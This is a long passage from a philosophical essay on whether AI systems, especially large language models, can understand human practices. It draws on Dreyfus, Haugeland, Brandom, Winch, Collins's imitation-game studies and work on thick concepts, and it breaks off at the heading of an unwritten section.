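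AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem. Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como metavocabulário pragmático em Robert Brandom*, illustrate it with two colleagues, Alan and Beto, who are in a bar late one afternoon. To decide whether Alan may suggest a beer, a programmer might write rules that colleagues may invite each other for a beer, that nobody should drink before going back to work, and that nobody should offer a drink to a recovering alcoholic. But the work may be so easy that one beer will do no harm. And Beto, who hasn't had a drink for two months, may say that he is happy to order water while Alan has his beer. Each new fact needs another rule, and the programmer also needs rules for deciding which rules apply.

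In another of their examples, some friends go out for a prawn stew, but the restaurant has run out. They should probably go elsewhere if the stew was a birthday present, chosen because it is one friend's favourite dish, but they may as well stay if the present was that the others would pay. Which facts are relevant depends on the point of the evening, so a machine that could not grasp the point of an activity would also misjudge what matters in it.

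Dreyfus mainly attacked hand-written symbolic programs, and he was largely right about them. Their designers assumed that intelligent behaviour comes from applying explicit rules to explicit facts, but skilled people rarely work this way. This criticism doesn't apply to trained networks. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a later edition of the book, Dreyfus (1992) accepted that networks might behave intelligently without any theory of the world, but he doubted that they would generalise from examples as people do. He told a story, possibly a legend, about an army network that learned to pick out photographs of tanks among trees. It seemed to do very well until someone realised that it had only learned to tell one day's light and shadows from another's. Dreyfus thought that a network would pick out the same similarities as we do only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions and had a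 body like ours that could be hurt.

This objection still applies to trained networks, and Perini-Santos and Barth give a better-documented example. Some image classifiers learned to recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, so they could miss an elephant in silhouette. Perini-Santos and Barth conclude that training does not solve the frame problem, because something still has to determine which features matter in which circumstances.

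LLMs are the best reply to Dreyfus. As recently as 2021, William Hasselberger's *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, in The New Atlantis, described interpreting the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" as a real problem for AI. Current LLMs easily work out that the raincoat was wet, and they can also advise Alan. They have no bodies, but the text they learn from is full of evidence about what people treat as relevant. Perini-Santos and Barth add that existing models usually keep to specific domains, but this is no longer true. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe LLMs as generalists that solve a vast range of tasks. An LLM might still match people's sense of relevance in familiar cases and depart from it in strange ones, as the elephant classifiers did. But we have to test whether it does, and Dreyfus's view that only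 something with a body and needs like ours would generalise like us now looks much too strong.

### Having something at stake

The sentence about the raincoat comes from Haugeland's 1979 paper "Understanding Natural Language". He thought computers lacked more than this sort of common sense. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises his idea of existential holism, that some events make sense only because of how they enlarge or diminish someone's sense of self, through guilt, shame or embarrassment. Haugeland gave an anecdote as an example and argued that nobody could translate it into German without understanding what was embarrassing about it. Computers have no sense of self for embarrassment to diminish, and Hasselberger quotes Haugeland's remark that "The trouble with Artificial Intelligence is that computers don't give a damn."

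Hasselberger applies this to *Othello*. To follow the play and make sense of Othello's suicide, we need to see that he loves Desdemona, or thinks he does, that Iago is lying to him out of bitterness, and that by the end Othello has destroyed something irreplaceable. We also need to be able to ask whether he really loved her or was merely obsessed. Hasselberger thinks we know concepts such as love, guilt and betrayal "from the inside", because we know how they affect our own lives, and that without these concepts the play would be just one event after another.

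Following a story requires grasping what is at stake for its characters. Haugeland's argument also needs the premise that one can grasp this only if something is at stake for oneself. His own example, translating an embarrassing anecdote into German, now counts against that premise because LLMs can do it competently. Readers who have never been jealous can also follow *Othello*. Haugeland could answer that these readers, like the atheist who understands the pilgrim, at least care about other things. He could also say that an LLM's translation depends on people who did care about being embarrassed. Both points are fair, but the first concerns what the LLM lacks and the second concerns how it got its knowledge, and neither gives us a question about *Othello* that it would get wrong.

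Haugeland would probably not have accepted that an agent meets his demand just by having lasting goals and being able to fail at them. In *Having Thought* (2000), he required that it have a sense of itself as somebody with a complete life of its own, which it particularly cares about. A delivery robot that returns to its charger when its battery is low has a goal, but we don't suppose that it cares whether the battery runs out. Whether a more sophisticated agent could care depends on whether caring is a functional state or requires feeling.

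### Problems that are not the machine's own

In the mid-1960s, Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was disturbed when people confided in it, and his own secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that the problems a creature faces shape its intelligence, and that human problems come from having a human body, depending on other people for years, and knowing that we will die. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he held that it could never face human problems in human terms. A program like Schank's might represent the meaning of "Will you come to dinner with me this evening?", but Weizenbaum found it hard to see how it could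 understand those words as expressing a shy young man's desperate longing for love. He admitted that his doubt did not prove it impossible.

He also argued that computers ought not to do some things. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he thought nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. And he thought it obscene to substitute a computer for a person in any role that involves respect, understanding and love between people, such as that of a psychotherapist, even if the computer could do the job.

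John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied to both claims in a hostile review of the book. Weizenbaum had attacked him for asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by the question if "tell" meant "eventually tell", especially if one person could teach the knowledge to another. He also wrote that computer psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted computer science was capable of it.

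McCarthy's answer about judges amounts to the short argument that machines can learn whatever people can explain to one another, and Weizenbaum has no strong reply to it. If facing a problem "in human terms" means facing it as one's own, with a human body and a human death ahead, no computer can do so, but little follows from this about what a computer can understand. If the phrase means hearing the longing in the young man's invitation, LLMs can often do that, at least if they know that he spent all afternoon rehearsing it. McCarthy's answer about psychotherapy is less convincing because he assumes that a cure is all anyone could want from a therapist. Someone who holds the mutuality claim would say that patients may also want another person to understand them.

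### Building speech out of simpler abilities

In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), the philosopher Robert Brandom stated more exactly what AI would have to achieve. He asked whether the ability to talk and reason could be built from abilities that involve no language. Someone who can multiply and subtract, for instance, can do long division by performing these operations in the right order, which Brandom calls algorithmic elaboration. Perini-Santos and Barth explain that his version of the AI thesis requires an algorithm that can combine some set of basic abilities into the ability to use a language. It also requires that something without language can have each of those basic abilities, since otherwise the thesis would be trivial.

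In this form, the thesis does not imply that thinking is manipulating symbols, since the basic abilities can include perceiving things and acting on them. It does not mention consciousness either. In the interview *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI* (Frápolli and Wischin, 2019), Brandom rejected the idea, which he attributed to Searle, that AI that cannot feel is unintelligible. He saw no reason in principle why computers could not come to use language as we do.

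Brandom's argument against the thesis concerns how people change their beliefs. Suppose the aunt hears from a nurse that her friend has asked to go home. She may have to revise her beliefs about where to go tomorrow, who will give him his morphine, and whether he had stopped caring where he was. If she then learns that the nurse was talking about the man in the next bed, she can leave these beliefs as they were. What follows from one belief depends on her other beliefs, so new information can undermine an inference that was good before. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic, and Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that it was the biggest technical obstacle to making computers full participants in our conversations.

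The aunt must also ignore almost everything else that has changed. The philosopher Jerry Fodor invented the word "fridgeon" for any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, but nobody needs to revise their beliefs about Saturn. Yet some properties of this kind matter a great deal, such as being a widow, which a woman can become because of an accident on another continent. Brandom argued that only creatures with language can pick out most of these properties, because doing so requires combining words. In his view, a creature can't ignore what it could never attend to, so nothing without language can selectively ignore these properties. He concluded that we have good reason to doubt that an algorithm could produce language from non-linguistic abilities.

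This argument has a gap, because the AI thesis requires only that an algorithm could produce the ability to ignore fridgeons from simpler abilities, just as long division comes from multiplication and subtraction. The thesis can therefore be true even if creatures without language cannot ignore fridgeons. Brandom also needs the claim that no algorithm can sort the relevant from the irrelevant, so his argument again depends on the frame problem.

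Brandom thought that people acquire such abilities through training. Following Wittgenstein, he took it to be simply a fact about us that training can lead someone who can do one thing to do another. Perini-Santos and Barth compare this with machine learning. Brandom's argument still applies to systems that learn from examples, because once an LLM's training is over, a computer runs it by multiplying and adding numbers, which a pocket calculator can do without any language. If an LLM can really talk, an algorithm has produced talk from non-linguistic abilities, and Brandom's conclusion is false, even though nobody could have written the algorithm by hand. If his conclusion is true, LLMs only seem to talk, and we might expect them to go wrong when one change of belief ought to affect many others. Perini-Santos and Barth also consider a weaker reading, on which algorithms may guide people from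 one frame to another but we cannot fully specify them. On that reading, the argument limits what we can explain rather than what a machine can do.

LLMs learn from people who can already talk. Human writing records what speakers ignored as well as what they mentioned, and almost none of it is about fridgeons. Brandom told Frápolli and Wischin that it would be much harder for a group of computers to give meaning to their own messages than for a computer to join a practice in which our words already have meanings. The capacity claim is only about whether a computer could understand our practices, so the difficulty of inventing new ones doesn't support it.

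### The debate about LLMs

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts to answer in place of one of them. This goes well until the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to have nothing useful to say. Current LLMs give sensible advice about bears, but they have read a lot about bears and the octopus had not. The example shows only that small talk between two islanders would be too little text to learn from, and leaves open whether more text could be enough.

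Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues popularised a similar view in 2021, when they described LLMs as "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns in text without understanding. Belshaw, in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, considers that paper out of date and points to a response by the philosopher Pete Wolfendale. Keller and Eisenmann reply to a related argument, that LLMs must rely on memorised patterns because their training rewards them only for predicting the next piece of text. They think this rests on a misconception about optimisation, because a simple objective can lead to complex abilities. Predicting what the aunt will say next, for example, is easier for a system that represents why she visits. They also review evidence that models have developed internal representations of specific concepts. They don't claim that LLMs understand things as people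 do, and they discuss tasks on which models fail in ways that people do not.

Philosophers who start from Brandom now disagree mainly about whether LLMs take part in language at all. For Brandom, asserting something means taking on a commitment that others can hold the speaker to. Leighton (2025) argues that LLMs are highly sensitive to the norms of language but not responsible to them, and still regards LLMs as genuine participants in a functional sense. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives them a smaller part, in which they produce candidate moves and people decide what standing those moves have. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*, holds that they only simulate assertion, and that sophisticated behaviour alone could not show otherwise. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that LLMs say nothing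 about the world by themselves, and that truth and meaning arise between a model and whoever is talking to it. None of these positions depends on LLMs giving bad answers, since an LLM could explain perfectly why a promise binds someone and still be unable to make one. They therefore bear much more on whether LLMs can take part in human practices than on whether LLMs can explain them.

### Would a machine understand arithmetic?

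Searle himself applied his argument to arithmetic. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", a computer will print "4", but he thought it had no idea that "4" means 4, or that it means anything at all. His argument therefore isn't specific to human activities, and it applies equally to the LLMs that, as Keller and Eisenmann report, reached gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

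In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser starts from the same case and draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that his pocket calculator apparently thinks, because we all say that calculators add and subtract, and calculating seems to be a kind of thinking. Searle's defenders can answer that the calculator only behaves as if it were calculating. Hauser also finds it ironic that people used to deny that animals had minds because animals could not do mathematics, and now deny that computers have minds because computers lack the emotions and senses we share with animals.

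Dreyfus's argument does not apply to simple arithmetic, because the rules determine in advance what is relevant to a sum. But he was contrasting closed tasks with open-ended ones, and many open-ended tasks have little to do with human goods. Someone repairing an old boiler has to notice which facts matter, just as someone comforting a friend does. Brandom's argument is about revising beliefs in general, so it also covers beliefs about boilers.

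Haugeland's 1979 paper comes closest to singling out human activities. He exempted a few restricted domains, such as playing chess, analysing mass spectra and booking flights, and held that even the most ordinary conversation outside them is full of "life and all its meanings". A machine can add up a restaurant bill without caring about anything. In later essays, though, Haugeland argued that understanding chess or physics also requires a commitment to its standards, such as a chess player's refusal to let an illegal move stand. By that reasoning, a machine that didn't care whether its sums were right would not understand arithmetic either. Weizenbaum's argument also singles out human problems, since he allowed that computers might become extremely intelligent in other ways. Both his argument and Haugeland's early one depend on the premise that nobody can grasp what is at stake for others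 without having something similar at stake. That premise is false if some people fully understand a practice in which they have never had a stake.

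## Whether an outsider can understand a practice

Some philosophers, drawing mainly on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, have argued that nobody can fully understand a practice from outside it, because its participants determine what counts as doing it correctly. If they are right, a machine that has read a million accounts of friendship is like a tourist at a religious service, who can describe every movement without knowing which ones matter.

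### Rules and forms of life

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who is told to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he protests that he was going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both his idea of the instruction and ours. The teacher could give him another rule for applying the first, but he might misapply that too. Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule cannot always consist in consulting a further rule. At some point people just go on as they were trained to, and others accept or correct what they do. This depends on a shared background of activities and reactions, which he called a form of life. He thought that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it, presumably because we share so little of its life.

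Like us, an LLM has learned from a finite number of examples, and it writes 1002 after 1000. So the argument does not show that a machine will continue the series differently from us. Wittgenstein's followers usually argue instead that producing the right numbers is not enough to count as following the rule. Following a rule requires being able to make mistakes, and they think this is possible only where other people can hold the rule-follower to a standard.

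### What the participants know

Peter Winch applied these ideas to the study of society in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (Pettit 2000) explains his example of voting. A man who marks a slip of paper is voting only if his country has the right sort of parliament and government and he knows how his mark bears on who governs afterwards. More generally, Winch held that the participants' rules determine whether two people are doing the same kind of thing. The philosophy blog Language Goes on Holiday (2014) gives the example of a Muslim washing before prayer and a surgeon washing before an operation. They might look much the same on film, but they are following different rules and could make different mistakes. The blog also points out that an observer can still count the two together. An epidemiologist might have good reason to do so, but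 she would then be studying hand-washing rather than prayer or surgery.

Winch took the same view of war and witchcraft. According to Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, he thought war makes no sense to anyone who looks only at the physical fighting. He also thought belief in witchcraft is one way people cope with conflict and misfortune, not a primitive substitute for science.

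Winch wrote that someone could know how probable every word of Chinese is without understanding Chinese or even knowing that it was a language. This reads like an objection to LLMs, but a table of word frequencies would not let anyone hold a conversation. Pettit adds that the person who understands Chinese is the one who can speak it, and LLMs can at least converse in it.

Pettit accepts much of Winch's account, including that understanding what people do means knowing the rules they go by and requires taking part in their way of life, "at least in imagination". That qualification allows some outsiders to understand a practice. But he thinks Winch was too quick to conclude that nobody could follow a rule alone. In principle, a solitary person could learn to tell good conditions for judging from bad ones, and could treat a judgement made in bad conditions as a possible mistake. Pettit regards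 our reliance on other people for these checks as a fact about our species, though a deep one. If so, a machine could conceivably get them in some other way.

Pettit also rejects Winch's suggestion that we can establish the laws of social life by reflecting on participants' ideas, much as logicians reflect on valid arguments. Nobody could find out in this way whether unemployment increases crime. *Winch's Idea at sixty-five* (2023) defends Winch and argues that sociology should be a second-order study, which has to get the concepts of a practice right before it can explain or criticise anything. This is compatible with Pettit's objection. Voters and officials settle what counts as a vote, but they may be wrong about how elections affect a country, and an outsider with good data could correct them.

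Charles Taylor also argued, in "Interpretation and the Sciences of Man" (1971), that some shared meanings help to make a practice what it is, rather than describing something that would exist anyway. For example, people can negotiate only if they see themselves as separate parties who may come to terms or walk away, and they can vote only if they distinguish a free choice from a forced one. Taylor contrasted negotiation with decision-making in the traditional Japanese village, where people prized unanimity and would have seen the emergence of two opposed parties as a breakdown of consensus. An observer who called their discussions bargaining would have misdescribed them, even with a perfect transcript.

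Taylor located these meanings in the practices rather than in each person's private opinions. An opinion survey could therefore miss them, but an outsider could learn them, since they are public. Taylor's observer goes wrong by applying concepts from his own society. An LLM is trained on texts from many societies, which might protect it from this mistake. But it might still describe the village in terms of bargaining, because its training data contains much more about bargaining.

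MacIntyre claims that people without experience of a practice are poor judges of its internal goods, but he leaves some room for outsiders when he discusses portrait painting in *After Virtue*. He allows that someone can become competent to judge portraits either as a painter or by being willing to learn systematically what portrait painters have to teach. A critic who has never painted can do the latter. It is less clear whether an LLM can, because painters teach partly by pointing things out to a pupil in front of a canvas.

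### Standing and understanding

*Asymmetric Communication*, by the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio, makes the strongest recent case that machines cannot understand human practices. It relies on Brandom's idea that people in a conversation keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements. If an aunt tells her niece that she will visit a friend in hospital on Sunday, she commits herself to going, and her niece can ask for an explanation if she doesn't. If she says that the ward is open on Sundays, her niece can ask how she knows, and may stop relying on her if she has no good answer.

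Fenoglio argues that when someone talks to an LLM, only the person keeps score of commitments and entitlements, and if anyone acts on the LLM's output, people answer for the consequences. Text that nobody reads has no standing. He thinks the same would be true of a more capable model, because his criterion is "positional" rather than behavioural. A speaker can undertake a commitment only from a position in which others can challenge them, sanction them and withdraw their entitlements. No behaviour could show that an LLM occupies such a position, just as seeing the winning move does not make a spectator a player.

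This is a good argument about standing, but Fenoglio also concludes that an LLM cannot understand, arguing that understanding exists only through participation. Standing and understanding can each exist without the other. If a government strips a woman of her citizenship, she loses her standing as a voter but understands elections as well as she did before. A shell company can sign contracts, owe money and face lawsuits, but it understands nothing. Fenoglio could reply that the woman learned about elections as a citizen, and that other people still hold her to what she says. Both points are true, but the first concerns how she came to understand elections and the second concerns what other positions she has. Neither shows that understanding elections consists in having a position. His argument therefore supports the participation claim much more than the capacity claim.

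Fenoglio leaves open whether new institutions could give artificial systems a position. He denies only that a machine could acquire one just by becoming more capable. A court might one day let an AI agent make binding offers, keep a public record of those the agent failed to honour, and restrict its later offers. We would then have to ask whether the court was holding the agent to account or only its owner. The answer might depend on whether losing its entitlements mattered to the agent.

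### Learning the language of a practice

How much outsiders understand is partly an empirical question. The sociologist Harry Collins spent many years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as black hole mergers. By the late 1990s he found that he could join in their technical discussions, although he could not do the calculations or help build the detectors. He called this ability interactional expertise, which means mastering the language of a practice without being able to carry it out. The physicists also had contributory expertise, the ability to carry out the practice itself.

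*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) explains that the idea of interactional expertise depends on separating language from practice. A community needs both, and its specialised language would probably decline if nobody was doing the work. But an individual can learn to understand the work by talking at length with the people who do it. Collins and Evans think that managers of technical projects, peer reviewers and coaches who do not play the sport rely on this. They also propose the bolder hypothesis that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

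Collins used the same idea to reinterpret Wittgenstein's lion. He argued that we would not understand a talking lion because most of its friends would have lions' bodies and interests. If a lion cub capable of conversation grew up among people, it would learn to talk about chairs as we do, even though its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on them. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat had made a similar point against Dreyfus, using the case of a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but, according to Sacks, spoke fluently. Collins agreed with Lenat that she could talk about activities the way other people do without doing them herself. He now thinks her case is weaker evidence about computers than it seemed, because she had a human brain, which evolved in creatures with human bodies.

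### Passing as an insider

Collins, Evans and their colleagues tested these ideas with the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A judge from some group questions two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. In a series of games in Cardiff, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and the judges could not tell them from people who had it. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers' explanation that colour-blind people spend their whole lives immersed in the language of people who see colours.

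If they are right, people who have not had this immersion should do worse. *Experiments with interactional expertise*, the 2006 report of the early games, generally found this. Judges could not distinguish full members of a group from people who were well socialised in its language, but they could distinguish full members from people who were not. For example, colour-blind people rarely explain at length what colour-blindness is like, and colour-blind judges were good at spotting people who were only pretending to be colour-blind. Collins and Evans later tried the game with people blind from a very early age. They expected to find a case in which language was not enough, and were surprised not to find one.

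Collins also tested himself, as *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) describes. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to him and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not decide which set was his, and the other two mistook his answers for the physicist's.

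About ten years later, when Collins was spending less time with the physicists, he took a harder test. A physics professor wrote eight new questions, such as whether someone could separate the signals from two pairs of merging neutron stars if they arrived a second apart. Nine people answered, including Collins, and the markers received all 72 answers in random order. They scored each answer from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum total was 32. The table shows the average total for each group.

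| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
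| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gravitational-wave physicists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and far above the astronomers and astrophysicists, who worked in the same department as those colleagues. Years of conversation about this particular science evidently helped much more than being a scientist. The social scientists who knew nothing about gravitational-wave physics gave everyone nearly the same mark. People who know little about a practice may likewise be unable to tell an LLM's answers from an expert's, whichever are better.

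Collins investigated why he had marked the physicists down. One question was about the advantages of putting a detector underground. He thought the main advantage was escaping small changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air, and that the physicists had got this wrong. His answer had been correct a decade earlier. Since then the physicists had found that the effect was small and that ripples in the ground were a more serious problem, which he would have learned from a short conversation.

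Collins also no longer knew whom to take seriously, and he found this loss harder to repair. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, had published a paper claiming that his detections of gravitational waves coincided with bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, but when Collins asked around, he found that he was the only person who had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. When the first real detection came in 2015, Collins read a batch of emails from 45 people and had a rough idea who about 20 of them were. He could follow the physics in the others' messages but could not tell how much weight their colleagues would give them.

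These results count strongly against the view that nobody can understand a practice without carrying it out. They are weaker evidence that someone can understand a practice in which they have no stake, a claim Haugeland and Weizenbaum would have denied. Collins had come to like the physicists and their project, and he had built much of his career on studying them. The games also had restrictions that helped him. Collins and Evans report that the earlier test excluded mathematical and personal questions, and that someone edited the answers to remove obvious clues of style. An LLM would now need less help with the mathematics, but it would know no better than Collins who the people in the personal questions were.

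### Colour without sight

John Locke thought that someone born blind could learn facts about colours but not understand them. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues tested this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also gave similar explanations and reasoned in similar ways about the colours of invented objects.

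This is almost the reverse of what Locke expected, since the blind participants were worse than sighted participants at the isolated facts but about as good at the reasons. Kim and colleagues concluded that conversation conveys explanations better than arbitrary facts, perhaps because people seldom mention that bananas are yellow. The finding gives some support to the view that people can convey the point of an activity in words. In an earlier study, Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults made very similar judgements about the meanings of verbs such as "peek", "glance" and "stare".

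None of this implies that the blind participants knew what yellow looks like. A woman born blind could explain why her sister wants a cheerful kitchen and thinks yellow would make it cheerful, but she could not see which of two yellows was more cheerful. If some internal goods can only be seen or felt, an outsider might know why people value them and still be unable to recognise a good example. The blind woman also knows what it is to enjoy a room for other reasons, such as its warmth or how voices sound in it, but nobody has shown that a machine has anything similar to draw on.

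### Autistic and non-autistic people

Another way to test the case against outsiders is to ask whether people understand their own group better. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued that autistic and non-autistic people have difficulty understanding each other because their experiences and expectations differ. He called this the double empathy problem. Psychologists have traditionally attributed the difficulty to a deficit in the autistic person.

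Some evidence supported him. In a 2016 study by Rosanna Edey and colleagues, people moved two triangles around to act out mental states and intentions such as mocking or coaxing. Non-autistic viewers were better at recognising these when the person who had moved the triangles was not autistic. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had 72 adults pass a story along nine chains of eight people, with each person retelling it to the next. The all-autistic chains preserved as much of the story as the all-non-autistic chains, but chains that alternated between autistic and non-autistic people lost more.

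Crompton and colleagues then ran a much larger study with 311 adults, published in 2025. The mixed chains no longer showed a disadvantage, and all three kinds of chain passed on information about equally well. The larger study should carry more weight. It is evidence against both the view that autistic people are generally worse at passing on information and the view that people have to share a way of experiencing the world to do it well.

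But retelling a story is a limited test, because someone could repeat every event in a story about a funeral without understanding why a mourner laughed. Edey's triangles come closer to testing that kind of understanding. Her result suggests that differences between people can still matter when they have to interpret movements instead of listening to an explanation. A chatbot usually gets the explanation, which would make its task easier.

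### Have LLMs been socialised?

Every outsider in these studies had a human body and human needs. The colour-blind participants had chosen clothes and waited at traffic lights, and Collins had argued with colleagues and worried about his reputation before he met any physicists. Each of them lacked one kind of experience and could use others to make sense of it. An LLM may have no experience to use. The studies show that language can fill a particular gap in someone's experience, but not that it can replace experience altogether. They also give no reason to think it can't, and an LLM has vastly more language to learn from than Collins did.

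Collins himself doubts that LLMs have learned in the right way. He had long held that computers lack intelligence because nobody can socialise them, whatever bodies they have. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that experts acquire much of their judgement by talking within small, closed groups, before anyone writes it down. LLMs learn mainly from writing and are left out of these conversations. In one example, scientists tried to build a new kind of laser from circuit diagrams, and many of the lasers didn't work. The diagrams did not show that one wire had to be short. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its odd habit of mounting a heavy component upside down above the laser. This kept the wire short, and some of them succeeded without knowing why.

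This is a good explanation of why an LLM might misjudge a new field or a closed community. It applies much less to practices such as friendship and mourning, which people have written about for thousands of years. Collins and Thorne themselves say that knowledge gradually passes from conversation into writing, so LLMs should do best with old and widely shared practices. They might still do badly with the customs of a single family or a newly opened hospital ward. That would be a limited version of the capacity claim, since the LLM would lack access to the explanations rather than the ability to follow them.

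Collins and Thorne also ran an experiment based on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025 they gave this version to 20 LLMs, all of which advised switching. They also explained the original problem to people, asked them about the new version, and used ten of the replies. All ten people considered that a survivor might rather have a goat, which gives milk and needs no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should usually stay with the original box, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one.

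The LLMs missed something about human needs that the people noticed, which is the kind of failure the capacity claim predicts. But the comparison was not quite fair. Collins and Thorne received 14 replies and discarded four, including two that gave an answer without reasons, so we do not know whether those two people had thought about goats. A famous puzzle also invites the usual assumption that everyone wants the car. A fairer test would be to ask a model directly what the survivors would want. If it could answer, it would have the necessary knowledge but would have failed to see its relevance when given the puzzle. That would be the kind of problem Dreyfus described, though not necessarily a permanent one.

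Collins and Thorne predict that LLMs will soon get their puzzle right, but only because people will have discussed it in writing or developers will have corrected the models by hand. They point out that ChatGPT once recommended switching even if the doors were made of glass, and later stopped making this mistake. Yet when Collins invented another variation, in which the goats leave droppings on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and they admit that they can't explain how. Their general claim that LLMs fail at kinds of question nobody has written about is too strong, because the models that did so well at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad were solving new problems. Collins and Thorne could reply that olympiad problems are new puzzles in an established practice, but the same is true of many situations in which people need to understand a friend.

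Collins and Thorne do not rule out that LLMs could be socialised. Now that models can handle speech, researchers could place one in a community of physicists and let it learn from their conversations, as Collins did. But Collins and Thorne think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins did too. They also think people learn from a structured series of groups rather than from whatever they overhear. By this standard, an LLM that sat in on a ward's handovers for a year, with the nurses correcting it as they would a student, would be better socialised than one that had read every nursing journal, though it might need something like nursing school first.

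## What formal arguments show about learning and matching human reasons

An LLM given a ward's handover conversations would have examples of visits that the nurses called tactful or clumsy. It would then have to apply those words to visits that nobody had described to it. "Tactful" expresses a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "brave" do. Some philosophers have argued that nobody could learn such a concept just by studying the things it applies to. Mathematical results also address what any learner can work out from examples or from watching what people do. These results apply to people as well as machines, so they are a useful check on arguments claiming that only machines would fail.

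### What cruel acts have in common

It can be cruel to mock a man's stammer, to leave a dog in a hot car, to tell a dying man the truth, or to lie to him. In a 1981 paper, the philosopher John McDowell accepted that two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way, such as what someone did or knew. But he pointed out that cruel acts might have nothing in common that we could describe without evaluating them. In that case no neutral term would cover exactly the same acts as "cruel", and we might have to understand what cruelty is to see why these acts belong together. Simon Blackburn called this idea shapelessness. Väyrynen notes in *Shapelessness in Context* that McDowell gave no positive argument for it and claimed only to be removing a "prejudice" against it.

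*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts, 2011) sets out an argument about outsiders that other philosophers developed from this idea. If "tactful" meant "has feature T, and is good because it has T", where we can describe T without evaluating anything, then an outsider who saw nothing good in tact could learn to spot T and use the word as accurately as anyone. But it seems unlikely that someone could tell tactful remarks from tactless ones without making any evaluations. The conclusion is that "tactful" does not have this kind of meaning.

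If an AI could not make evaluations, this would support the capacity claim. But Roberts shows that the argument works only against the simplest analysis of thick concepts. Whether T makes something good might depend on the context, in ways that no rule could capture. Or "tactful" might specify only a sort of feature, such as one connected with concern for people's feelings, and leave open which features of that sort make a remark good. If so, a fixed set of features could make remarks tactful, and outsiders would fail only because that set is too hard to detect. That is less of an obstacle for a machine, which may find patterns that people can't.

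Väyrynen also doubts that shapelessness is specific to evaluative concepts. For all we know, pains have nothing in common that we could describe without psychological terms, and he thinks many other ordinary concepts are similar. If shapelessness prevented machines from learning a concept, the problem would extend well beyond evaluative concepts such as cruelty and tact.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, agreed with McDowell that how people extend a thick concept to new cases depends on their interest in using it. But he allowed that a sympathetic observer could follow a community's use of a concept, anticipate it, and even join in discussions about it, without sharing the community's values. To do this, the observer has to grasp the point of the concept in imagination, not just treat it as a strange way of sorting neutral facts.

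Williams compared this observer to someone who knows a school's slang but does not belong to the school. If the pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", the outsider can't properly say "Robertson is at Weeds", because only members of the school may use the word. He can still report that a pupil said it, and that what the pupil said is true. Williams thought thick concepts were a deeper case of the same thing, because the observer has no word of his own for exactly what the locals are talking about.

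An LLM might be in a position similar to that of Williams's observer. It could know which visits the nurses would call tactful, and why, without having the standing to call a visit tactful itself. That would support the participation claim and count against the capacity claim. However, the observer, like the atheist who understands the pilgrim, has values of his own to reason from, and a machine may not.

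### How learners go on to new cases

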